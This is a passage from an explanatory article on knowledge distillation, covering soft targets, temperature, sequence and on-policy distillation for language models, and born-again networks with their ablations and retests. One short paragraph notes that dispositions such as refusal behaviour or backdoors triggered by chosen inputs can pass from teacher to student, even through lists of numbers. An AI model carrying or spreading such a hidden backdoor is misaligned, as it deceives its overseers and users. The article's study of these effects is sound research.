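# Knowledge distillation, born-again networks and the behaviour of student models

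## How a student is trained on a teacher's probabilities

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them example by example until the outputs are close to chosen targets. In ordinary training the targets are correct answers, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. In distillation they are the teacher's outputs for the same photograph, including the probabilities it gave to other answers. Developers mostly use distillation to get a small model that needs less computation than a large one and performs nearly as well.

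Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that students with exactly the same design as their teachers could become more accurate than the teachers. Retraining might also improve behaviour, making the student harder to trick, less biased or safer than its teacher, but it might equally pass on the teacher's faults. The result depends largely on what information passes from teacher to student during training.

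### Origins

The idea predates the current generation of neural networks. In 1996 the statisticians Leo Breiman and Nong Shang wanted to replace an ensemble of decision trees (a group of models that pool their predictions) with a single tree. According to *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), they used the ensemble to create a new data set and built from it one "born-again" tree that was nearly as accurate as the ensemble.

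Ten years later, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) shrank large ensembles in a similar way and called it model compression. They wanted models that could run on devices with little computing power, such as hearing aids. They ran unlabelled data through the ensemble, recorded its scores and trained a small neural network on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate.

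Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present name and usual form. They thought the approach had been held back because people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could be transferred to a network of another shape. They proposed treating the knowledge as the mapping from inputs to outputs, so that any network able to compute roughly the same mapping can acquire it.

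### Logits, temperature and dark knowledge

Take a teacher that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. For each photograph it computes one raw score per answer, a logit. Suppose the logits for one picture are 5, 3 and −1. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's logit for answer $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in normal use. At $T = 1$ the three exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.88 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.002 for truck. At $T = 4$ the same logits give 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Raising the temperature keeps the ranking the same but increases the small probabilities, so truck goes from roughly one chance in 460 to one in eight.

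These small probabilities contain information that the bare label "cat" lacks. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but gives "carrot" a far smaller one. Among handwritten digits, one particular 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. The teacher learns these resemblances as a side effect of learning to classify, without any labels for them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named this information "dark knowledge" in a set of slides with that title. At a temperature of 1, the small probabilities are too close to zero to have much effect on training. Raising the temperature makes them larger, so they affect training more. The full set of probabilities, softened or not, makes up the student's soft targets, as opposed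 to the hard target of a single correct label.

### The loss

Training needs one number for how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the target probabilities $p$. Cross-entropy supplies it:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

With an ordinary label, $p$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the student's probability for the right answer. With soft targets every answer contributes. Cross-entropy also splits into two parts:

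$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first part, the teacher's entropy, measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are, and the student cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Lowering the cross-entropy is therefore the same as lowering the KL divergence, and papers on distillation use the two interchangeably.

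The standard loss mixes both kinds of target:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

In this formula, $y$ is the true label, the superscripts give the temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the label and the teacher. Both terms use the same student logits, but at different temperatures. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1, like any other network.

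Training on the soft targets alone works quite well and can use unlabelled data. Hinton and colleagues got better results by also training on the true labels, usually with considerably less weight than the soft targets. Their explanation is that a small student can rarely match the teacher exactly, so it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer. The true labels also matter for improving on the teacher, because they pull the student away from the teacher's predictions wherever those are wrong.

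The factor $T^2$ looks odd until one works out the gradient, the quantity that determines how far each training step moves the student. Write $z_i$ for the student's logits. Then

$$\log q_k = \frac{z_k}{T} - \log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

Raising $z_i$ a little increases the first term by $1/T$ when $k = i$, and for every $k$ it increases the logarithm of the sum by $q_i/T$. Weighting each $\log q_k$ by $-p_k$ and adding up, with the $p_k$ summing to 1, leaves

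$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

Training raises the student's logit for an answer when the teacher gives that answer a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it when the teacher gives a lower one.

Suppose an untrained student gives cat, dog and truck a probability of one third each. With the hard label "cat", the gradients for the three logits are −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the "dog" and "truck" logits drop by the same amount. With the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 4, the gradients are −0.053, 0.0005 and 0.053. The "dog" logit hardly moves while the "truck" logit falls, so training on even a single photograph starts to separate the two wrong answers.

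These soft gradients are also about twelve times smaller than the hard one for "cat". Part of the shrinkage comes from the $1/T$ in front. The rest comes from the flattening of both distributions, which brings $q_i$ and $p_i$ closer together. When the temperature is high compared with the logits, $e^x$ is close to $1+x$, and if both sets of logits average zero over the $N$ answers, the gradient becomes approximately

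$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

So the gradient falls with the square of the temperature. In the example, raising the temperature from 4 to 8 cuts the gradient for "cat" from 0.053 to 0.014, close to the predicted factor of four. Multiplying the soft term by $T^2$ cancels this reduction. Without the correction, raising the temperature would also unintentionally weaken the teacher's influence.

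The approximation also shows that matching logits directly is distillation at a very high temperature, because minimising the squared difference between student and teacher logits gives a gradient proportional to $z_i - v_i$. Hinton and colleagues describe the earlier approach of Caruana's group as this kind of logit matching. At lower temperatures, training puts little weight on matching the logits of answers to which the teacher gives very low probability. This could help, because the teacher's own training barely constrained those logits and they may be mostly noise, or it could hurt, because they may contain dark knowledge. When Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on digits, the effect of temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units in each of two layers, every temperature above 8 gave about the same result. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between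 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones. Ignoring the most negative logits apparently helps a student that is too small to copy everything.

### A student that never saw a 3

The digit experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher had two layers of 1,200 units and was trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, and with small random shifts of the images. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer, made 146 errors when trained on the labels without dropout or shifted images. It made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. None of its own training images were shifted, so the benefit of the shifting must have reached it through the teacher's probabilities.

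Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images on which they trained the student. The student still had an output for "3", and its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to that output on images of other digits. These probabilities were higher for some 2s and 8s than for others. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87% of the threes.

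Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student had learned a very low bias for "3", since no training image was a 3. Each output has a bias, a constant that the network adds to the logit whatever the image. Raising the bias for "3" by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, of which only 14 were on 3s, so the student now classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly.

The correction also increased errors on the other nine digits from 73 to 95. Hinton and colleagues chose the value 3.5 because it gave the best overall result on the test set, which contains 3s. Without 3s to test on, they would not have known how large to make the correction. The student could learn what a 3 looks like from the soft targets, but information about how often to expect one had to come from elsewhere. Similarly, in a more extreme version of the experiment, a student trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of all test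 digits wrong, and lowering the biases for those two digits by 7.6 reduced this to 13.2%.

The effect also held on a harder problem than digits, in a speech recogniser close to the one then used on Android phones. Trained on about 700 million short slices of sound, the model labelled 58.9% of test slices correctly. The same design trained on 3% of the data with hard labels peaked at 44.5% and then got worse. Trained on 3% of the data with soft targets from the full model, it reached 57.0%, though the teacher had learned from all of the data. Pooling the predictions of ten such models, each trained from different random starting values, raised accuracy to 61.1%. A single student of the same size, distilled from the pool, reached 60.8%, which was better than the average model in the pool.

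### What a language model's student receives

A language model generates text by repeating the same kind of classification. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token according to the resulting probabilities, and appends it to the text. A student can learn from the teacher's probabilities, from text the teacher generates, or from the teacher's scores of the student's own text.

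Logit distillation is the most direct adaptation of the method for images. The student reads a text and, at every position, tries to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied this to machine translation and called it word-level distillation. The loss is the soft cross-entropy described above, summed over all the positions in a sentence. This gives the student a lot of information. In one of their experiments, the vocabulary had 50,000 words, so naming a single word would convey at most about 16 bits, whereas the teacher's output assigns a probability to every word. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a company selling answers through a chat window may not reveal, and in its usual form both models must use the same vocabulary.

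Sequence distillation needs only text. Kim and Rush reasoned that a translation is good or bad as a whole, so the student should match the teacher's probabilities for complete sentences. Because there are far too many possible sentences to sum over, they had the teacher translate each training sentence, using a search for its most probable output, and trained the student on the result as if a human had written it. On average, this single output carried just 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German–English and 2.3% for Thai–English. The method still worked, and for German–English it did better than the word-level version. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

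Sequence distillation and logit distillation are closely related. If the teacher's texts are sampled at random, rather than chosen as the most probable, the average loss on them equals the loss against the teacher's full distribution over texts. The student doesn't see the individual probabilities, but the relative frequencies of tokens over many texts still reflect them. With limited data, these frequencies give only a noisy estimate. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) describe the distinction between the methods as central to which properties of a teacher reach a student, since sequence distillation shows the student only the output text, while logit distillation provides the whole distribution at every position.

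Both methods have a weakness when they train the student on text it did not write. In use, the student continues from its own words. Once it makes a mistake of a kind the teacher would not make, it is continuing from text unlike any in its training, and another mistake becomes more likely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that, in the worst case, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the text's length.

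On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token, including those that follow a wrong turn. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Learning from a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for the finished result, is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. To extend the comparison, on-policy distillation is like having the grandmaster grade every move of the novice's own game.

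Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, put the fixed-text and on-policy versions into one formula:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fixed texts}}[D] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's texts}}[D]$$

$D$ is the average divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the share of training text that the student writes itself. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary logit distillation on existing text. In each round, the loss treats the student's text as fixed and corrects only the probabilities along it, which keeps training stable. Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students between 4 and 38 times smaller. Training on the student's own text improved summarisation 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did, translation 1.7 times as much and arithmetic 1.9 times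 as much. All these students could write passable text before this training began; otherwise, the teacher would have had little usable text to correct.

The formula allows different choices of $D$. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, defined earlier, weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights it by the student's. If the student could match the teacher perfectly, minimizing either divergence would give the same result. A smaller student usually cannot, so the choice of $D$ affects how it compromises.

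Suppose the teacher gives two good continuations a probability of 0.495 each and a bad one 0.01. Student A gives each continuation a third, while student B gives the first 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. Forward KL is 0.36 for A and 1.59 for B, because B gives very little probability to the second continuation, which the teacher rates as highly as the first. Reverse KL is 0.91 for A and 0.63 for B, because A would produce the bad continuation a third of the time. Forward KL therefore tends to produce a student that covers everything the teacher might write, plus some things it would not, while reverse KL tends to produce a narrower and more reliable student. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the better choice varied with the task, and moving towards reverse KL reduced the diversity of the output.

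Grading the student's own text also has problems. In a common version that uses less computation, the teacher supplies only its probability for the token the student chose. A low score makes the student less likely to choose that token without indicating which one should replace it. The teacher may also be a poor judge of text it would never have written. In one mathematical study that Song and Zheng discuss, the teacher became less accurate at completing a solution as the student-written beginning got longer. Song and Zheng also report that, in pretraining experiments with a fixed student size and training budget, stronger teachers help up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse.

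### Current use

Distillation is now a routine step in building language models, at least among developers who publish their methods. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning texts from its R1 model, and Mansurov and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the model families in which distillation is used to improve the smaller models. The Chinese developers Xiaomi and Zhipu use on-policy distillation for MiMo and GLM-5, respectively.

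On-policy distillation is appealing partly because it can take less compute than reinforcement learning. Song and Zheng report that distilling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way took 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and that the distilled model scored higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The comparison covers only the distillation stage and excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

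Distillation is now used to combine models as well as to make them smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then merged them into a single model by on-policy distillation with reverse KL, using the experts as teachers. Much of such a model's behaviour comes from other models' probabilities, so any fault that survives distillation can pass directly into a finished product.

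### What "better behaved" can mean

The soft-target loss is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities as its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes, so it does not favour a student that behaves better than its teacher. Any improvement has to come from somewhere else, such as the true labels, the student's failure to match the teacher exactly, the student's behaviour on inputs outside the training data, or corrections made to the teacher beforehand.

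Researchers looking for improvement in students have measured different things. Work on born-again networks measured accuracy on new data, the share of unseen examples that a student gets right. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) concerns resistance to manipulation. It uses the same high-temperature training in the hope that small, deliberate changes to an input will no longer alter the answer. Studies of fairness compare a model's errors or judgements across groups of people. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a student trained on a teacher's text can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

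The remaining studies examine dispositions, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, states a particular preference, or has a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger). Dispositions are the hardest to check by reading the training data, because some can pass to a student even through lists of numbers.

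## Born-again networks that beat identical teachers

A distilled student learns from a teacher's outputs and is normally also smaller than the teacher. Furlanello and colleagues wanted to know the effect of the training alone, so they gave the student the same design and number of parameters as the teacher. Such a student saves no computation, so it is only worth having if it outperforms the teacher, which it did on most of the tasks they tried.

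Yim, Joo and colleagues (2017) reported a similar result a year earlier in *A Gift From Knowledge Distillation*. Their student learned to match how the teacher's activations relate from one layer to another, which they called the flow between layers. It learned faster and became more accurate than a network of the same size trained without a teacher. Furlanello and colleagues objected that this more elaborate loss had not been shown to beat ordinary distillation. When they tried copying the teacher more closely, for example by penalising differences in activations or sharing the teacher's first and last layers, the students did slightly worse than those that only matched the teacher's probabilities.

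### The procedure

The first step is to train a teacher on the true labels until it stops improving. The second is to create a new network of the same design, with starting parameters drawn from a different random seed. This student then trains on the same images, following the same schedule, with the teacher's probabilities as its targets. The true labels can be included or left out. Once finished, the student becomes the teacher of another new network, and so on for as many generations as one likes. At the end, the predictions of $k$ generations can be averaged into an ensemble:

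$$\hat f^{\,k}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x,\theta_i)$$

Here $f(x,\theta_i)$ is the output of generation $i$, with parameters $\theta_i$, for the image $x$.

The student trains on no new images and inherits no parameters. The temperature stays at 1, which leaves the small probabilities unchanged. The name comes from Breiman and Shang's born-again trees. Furlanello and colleagues also cite Marvin Minsky's idea that a child's spurts in intelligence come from new internal "students" trained in the background by an older self.

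### Results on small photographs

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 10,000 kept for testing. The main networks were DenseNets, in which each layer passes its output to all the later layers in its block. The two numbers in a DenseNet's name are its depth and its growth factor, the number of new features each layer adds. The table gives the percentage of test images each network got wrong. The students in the table trained only on the teacher's probabilities, and the later generations descend from the student in the "other seed" row.

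| | DenseNet-112-33 | DenseNet-90-60 | DenseNet-80-80 | DenseNet-80-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 18.25 | 17.69 | 17.16 | 16.87 |
| Student | 16.95 | 16.69 | 16.36 | 16.00 |
| Student, other seed | 17.61 | 16.62 | 16.26 | 16.13 |
| 2nd generation | 17.22 | 16.44 | 16.30 | 16.13 |
| 3rd generation | 16.59 | 16.72 | 15.50 | – |
| Two averaged | 15.77 | 15.39 | 15.46 | 15.13 |
| Three averaged | 15.68 | 15.74 | 15.14 | 14.90 |

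Every first-generation student beat its teacher. For DenseNet-90-60, the error fell from 17.69% to 16.69%, or 100 fewer mistakes on the test set. The smallest student, with 6.3 million parameters, nearly matched the largest teacher, which had eight times as many. The best single network was the third generation of DenseNet-80-80, with an error of 15.5%, close to the best published result for any single network at the time.

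Later generations helped less reliably. DenseNet-90-60's third generation was worse than its second, and DenseNet-80-120 showed no improvement. Some of this variation is probably chance. Two DenseNet-112-33 students of the same teacher, differing only in their random seed, were 0.66 points apart, half the better student's gain. Most of the table's entries come from a single run, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

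Averaging produced the lowest errors, though adding a third member to the DenseNet-90-60 ensemble raised its error. For DenseNet-80-120, the third member was the original teacher because there was no third generation. Furlanello and colleagues compared these ensembles with a published ensemble of four networks, which had an error of 15.68%. They did not compare them with ensembles of the same number of copies trained separately on the labels, so it is unclear from their figures whether the chain of teachers is a good way to build an ensemble.

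The students did not need the true labels on CIFAR-100. Adding them back to the loss made all four students worse, raising the error of DenseNet-90-60, for example, from 16.69% to 16.93%. The teachers got nearly 100% of the training images right, so their top answer was almost always the label. Students trained without labels learned only from their teachers' probabilities and still did better than those teachers, so the improvement did not come from using labels to correct the teachers' mistakes.

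### Language models still needed the labels

Furlanello and colleagues also tried the procedure on two LSTMs, an older type of language model, using the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 70 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 70 equally likely words. The larger model's perplexity on test text fell from 71.87 to 68.56, and the smaller one's from 80.05 to 76.97.

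The student language models improved only when they trained on the true next words as well as the teacher's probabilities. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that this is because the teachers were far from perfect at predicting even their own training text. When a teacher gives the actual next word a low probability, the student needs the label to learn which word came next.

### Exceptions and what went unmeasured

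On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object instead of 100, three of the eight students made more errors than their teachers, although the paper describes the students' errors as systematically lower than or equal to the teachers'. Error rose from 3.37% to 3.54% for DenseNet-80-120, from 3.77% to 3.86% for Wide-ResNet-28-10, and from 3.48% to 3.49% for DenseNet-80-80, which is one extra mistake in 10,000. All three are large networks that had little room to improve. DenseNet-90-60 improved the most, from 3.81% to 3.5%. On CIFAR-100, one of four Wide-ResNets also got slightly worse, from 20.88% to 20.93%.

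These reversals are small, and most of the evidence points the other way. Furlanello and colleagues measured only error rates and perplexity, which is a more serious limitation for anyone hoping for better-behaved students. They did not test whether the students were harder to fool with altered images, or whether their mistakes fell more heavily on some classes than on others. Error rates also don't show which mistakes changed. A student that made 1,669 mistakes where its teacher made 1,769 might have fixed 100 and kept the rest, or fixed 600 and made 500 new ones.

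### Students of a different design

The gains did not depend on an exact match between student and teacher. With DenseNet-90-60 as the teacher, a DenseNet student with twice the depth and narrower layers reached 16.43%, better than the identical student. One with half the depth reached 16.95%. Halving the number of features between stages was much more harmful and gave 19.83%.

The same teacher also trained ResNets, which add each block's output to its input, whereas DenseNets concatenate the two. These students reused the teacher's first and last layers, kept them frozen, and learned everything in between. A student with four blocks per stage had an error of 19.63% when trained without the teacher and 17.13% with it, which beat the teacher's 17.69% even though DenseNets are generally the stronger design. A student with one block per stage also improved with the teacher, but its error of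 19.12% was still higher than the teacher's.

In the opposite direction, Wide-ResNets of four sizes each trained a DenseNet-90-60:

| Teacher | Teacher's error | DenseNet-90-60 student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 30.05 | 24.93 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 25.32 | 18.49 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 20.88 | 17.52 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 19.08 | 16.79 |

All four students beat their teachers, some by a wide margin. But a DenseNet-90-60 trained on the labels alone has an error of 17.69%, so the students of the two weakest teachers would have done better without a teacher. The result for Wide-ResNet-28-10 is more impressive because its student clearly beat the label-trained DenseNet, even though the teacher itself was worse than that DenseNet.

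### Splitting the gradient

Why should a network's own probabilities be better training targets than the truth? Furlanello and colleagues looked for an answer in the gradient. At a temperature of 1, the gradient derived earlier is simply $q_i - p_i$. Write $*$ for the correct answer. With a hard label, the gradient is $q_* - 1$ for the correct answer and $q_i$ for each wrong one. With the teacher's probabilities it has these two parts:

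$$\underbrace{q_* - p_*}_{\text{ground-truth term}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{q_i - p_i \quad (i \neq *)}_{\text{dark-knowledge term}}$$

The dark-knowledge term carries the teacher's view of the wrong answers. The ground-truth term contains none of that. It is the ordinary gradient for the correct answer, except that the teacher's confidence $p_*$ has replaced the 1. (The paper adds all these entries together, but over a full set of answers they always sum to zero, so it is better to read them as a list.)

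Suppose the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for one photograph and 0.6 for another, and an untrained student gives it 0.01 for both. Hard labels would produce a gradient of −0.99 for each photograph. The teacher's targets produce −0.98 and −0.59, so the second photograph influences the student much less. This looks like importance weighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. Weighting the hard-label gradient by the teacher's confidence, $p_*(q_* - 1)$, gives almost the same numbers, −0.98 and −0.594.

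Importance weighting is a fair description of distillation only early in training, because the resemblance fades as the student learns. When the student's probability for the second photograph reaches 0.6, the distillation gradient is zero and the probability stops rising. The weighted label still gives a gradient of −0.24, which keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

This left two possible explanations. Dark knowledge might matter, as Hinton and colleagues had proposed, or the teacher's outputs might only show which photographs should count less in training. Furlanello and colleagues tested these explanations with two ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see how much of the benefit remains.

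In the first, confidence weighting, the student trained on hard labels and never saw the teacher's probabilities for individual answers. The teacher supplied only a weight for each photograph $s$ in a batch of $b$, based on its highest probability:

$$w_s = \frac{\max_i p_{i,s}}{\sum_{u=1}^{b} \max_i p_{i,u}}$$

In the second, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities with the top one left in place and the rest shuffled among the other answers. A photograph of a wolf might then have its second-highest probability on "teapot". The shuffling preserved the teacher's confidence in its top answer and the sizes of the other probabilities, but removed the information about which objects resemble each other.

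The next table shows how many percentage points each version took off the teacher's error on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Full probabilities | Confidence weighting | Shuffled wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 1.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 0.87 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

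Confidence weighting improved two networks, left one unchanged and made the largest worse. The paper reports three improvements out of four, but the DenseNet-80-80 result is a tie. So reweighting the images explains little of the gain. Shuffled probabilities helped every time and kept a little over a third of the gain on average, even though they contain false information about which objects look alike. Softer targets seem useful in themselves, at least when the amount of softening varies with the teacher's uncertainty about each image.

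That leaves about three-fifths of the gain for dark knowledge in the original sense, which is the information about which small probability belongs to which answer. This fraction is only rough, because each entry comes from a single run and results differ so much between seeds. The ranking is more secure, because the full probabilities gave the best results for all four networks and would still have done so with the students from the other seed.

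### More tolerant teachers

If softer targets are useful, a less confident teacher might train better students. In *Training Deep Neural Networks in Generations*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2018) first reran the born-again procedure with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The teacher classified 71.55% of test images correctly. Its first student was slightly worse, at 71.41%, but the fourth generation reached 72.52%.

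They also recorded that, on the training images, the teacher put an average of 99.28% of its probability on its top answer and 0.57% on its second. By the fourth generation, these figures were 98.28% and 1.24%. If the DenseNet teachers were equally confident, confidence weighting would have given almost every photograph the same weight, which may be why that ablation had so little effect. It is more surprising that dark knowledge had any effect when it made up less than 1% of the probability.

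Yang and colleagues then trained the first teacher to be deliberately "tolerant". They added a term to its loss that penalises the gap between its highest probability $f_{(1)}$ and the average of the next four:

$$L = \eta\,H(y,f) + (1-\eta)\Big[f_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{k=2}^{5} f_{(k)}\Big]$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how much confidence remains. In the best setting, an ideal teacher would assign 0.6 to its top answer and divide the other 0.4 among four runners-up, usually objects that resemble the one in the picture. Each later generation trained on a mixture of true labels and the previous generation's probabilities.

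Training the first teacher to be tolerant made it less accurate but its descendants more accurate. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a normally trained 18-layer ResNet had an error of 30.50%. The tolerant teacher's error was 32.52%, but its first student's was 30.28% and the fifth generation's was 29.60%. On CIFAR-100, a 100-layer DenseNet had an error of 22.20% with normal training and 23.96% as a tolerant teacher. The error fell to 20.51% in the second generation, then rose to 21.27% by the fifth.

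Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the labels in the mixture. With a label weight of 0.6, the ideal student's confidence is 0.6 plus 0.4 times its teacher's. Confidence that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.84, 0.94 and 0.97 over the next three generations, so the teachers soon become strict again. This explanation fits the tolerant runs but not the ordinary born-again run, in which confidence fell from one generation to the next. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) attributes the gains over several generations to this growing uncertainty and to more varied predictions.

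It is less clear that the extra probability has to go to similar-looking objects. In the ResNet experiments, the best accuracy over ten generations was 72.61% with a normal first teacher and 73.72% with the best tolerant one. But a teacher trained with label smoothing, which spreads the extra probability evenly over all the classes, led to 73.46%, better than two of the three tolerant settings. Picking the best of ten generations by test accuracy inflates all of these figures.

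### Retests with images

Later experiments support the gain from one round of retraining but not the gain from a longer chain. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), the result after five generations depended on the size of the network. A small ResNet with about 70,000 parameters got worse, with an error of 13.5% on CIFAR-10 compared with 12.6% when trained on labels alone. A Wide-ResNet ten times larger improved from 6.4% to 6.1%.

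On ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet had an error of 30.24% when trained without a teacher and 30.57% when trained with an identical network as its teacher. Distillation helped early in training but hurt towards the end, apparently because a network this small could not fit both the teacher and the labels. Dropping the teacher partway through and finishing on the labels alone reduced the error to 29.01%. Another generation did not improve on that.

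Born-again students can also beat well-trained teachers. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) noted in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* that many published teachers were well below the accuracy their designs could reach, so the students' gains might have come only from poor teacher training. They trained stronger teachers using heavy data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images), and the students still did better. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet rose from 78.22% to 80.71%, a larger improvement than without the augmentation.

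Repeating the process added almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, the same design's accuracy rose from 97.15% to 97.40% in one round, then went to 97.36% and 97.38% over the next two. Without augmentation, it rose from 95.57% to 95.84%, then dropped to 95.60%. A network trained once with sharpness-aware minimisation and no teacher reached 96.25%. So even where self-distillation works, it may not be the best use of a second training run.

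Both retests also compared the born-again ensemble with an equal number of independently trained networks, which the original paper had not done. The born-again ensemble did worse in both. For the Wide-ResNet in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, its error was 5.2%, against 4.9% for the independent networks. Pham and colleagues found that the match between a student's logits and its teacher's grew closer with each generation. Averaging helps most when the members make different mistakes, and a chain of students gradually loses that variety.

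### Retests with language models

Interest in the method has revived because developers have spare computing power but are running short of good text. In *BabyLM Challenge*, Nair, Hancharova and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small language models on only 10 million words and found "consistent and modest" gains on two standard language tests.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a closer equivalent of the original experiment. The teacher was a language model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens. It then generated new text without any prompt, and a fresh model of the same design trained on a mixture of that text and the original. With this form of sequence distillation, the student's loss on unseen text was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way. The student's perplexity was therefore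 about 13% lower, compared with a 5% reduction for the larger model on the Penn Treebank. According to a curve fitted to several model sizes, ordinary training on this text would level off at a loss of roughly 3.43 however large the model became.

Mixing in the real text was essential here too, because it prevented model collapse, in which models trained on their predecessors' output can get steadily worse. As with images, pooling independent models gave better results. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, though it takes three times the computation to run. Distilling an ensemble of eight into one 300-million-parameter student gave a loss of 3.36, so a single identical teacher provided about two-thirds of the improvement available from eight.

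Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, built the chain of teachers into a single training run. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, passing over them many times. After every two passes they saved a copy of the model and used it as the teacher for the next two, alongside the true next tokens. Unlike a born-again network, each student started from its teacher's parameters, although a sharp rise in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) first moved it away from them. At the end they combined 128 saved copies into a weighted ensemble.

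That ensemble had a loss of 3.0034, against 3.0476 for eight independent models given the same total number of passes. Without the distillation term, its loss was 3.0283, so the chain of teachers accounts for a little over half of the advantage. The rest comes from the many saved copies and their weighting. As in the image experiments, Mandal and colleagues saw distillation make neighbouring copies more alike, but this time each copy improved enough to outweigh the lost variety.

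## Repeated self-distillation in regression

In the image experiments, the first round of retraining usually helped and later rounds often did not. Networks are too complicated for an exact calculation of why, but the same procedure can be solved exactly in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of choosing among classes. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) calculates what happens when a regression model repeatedly trains on its own predictions. Each round weakens all the patterns in the data, some much faster than others. This can remove noise at first, but enough rounds remove all the patterns.

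### What a single fit keeps

Take $K$ training points, each with an input $x_k$ and a numerical label $y_k$. Many different curves pass close to them. Regularisation chooses among these curves by adding a penalty for complexity, so the fitted function $f$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x_k)-y_k\big)^2 + c\,R(f)$$

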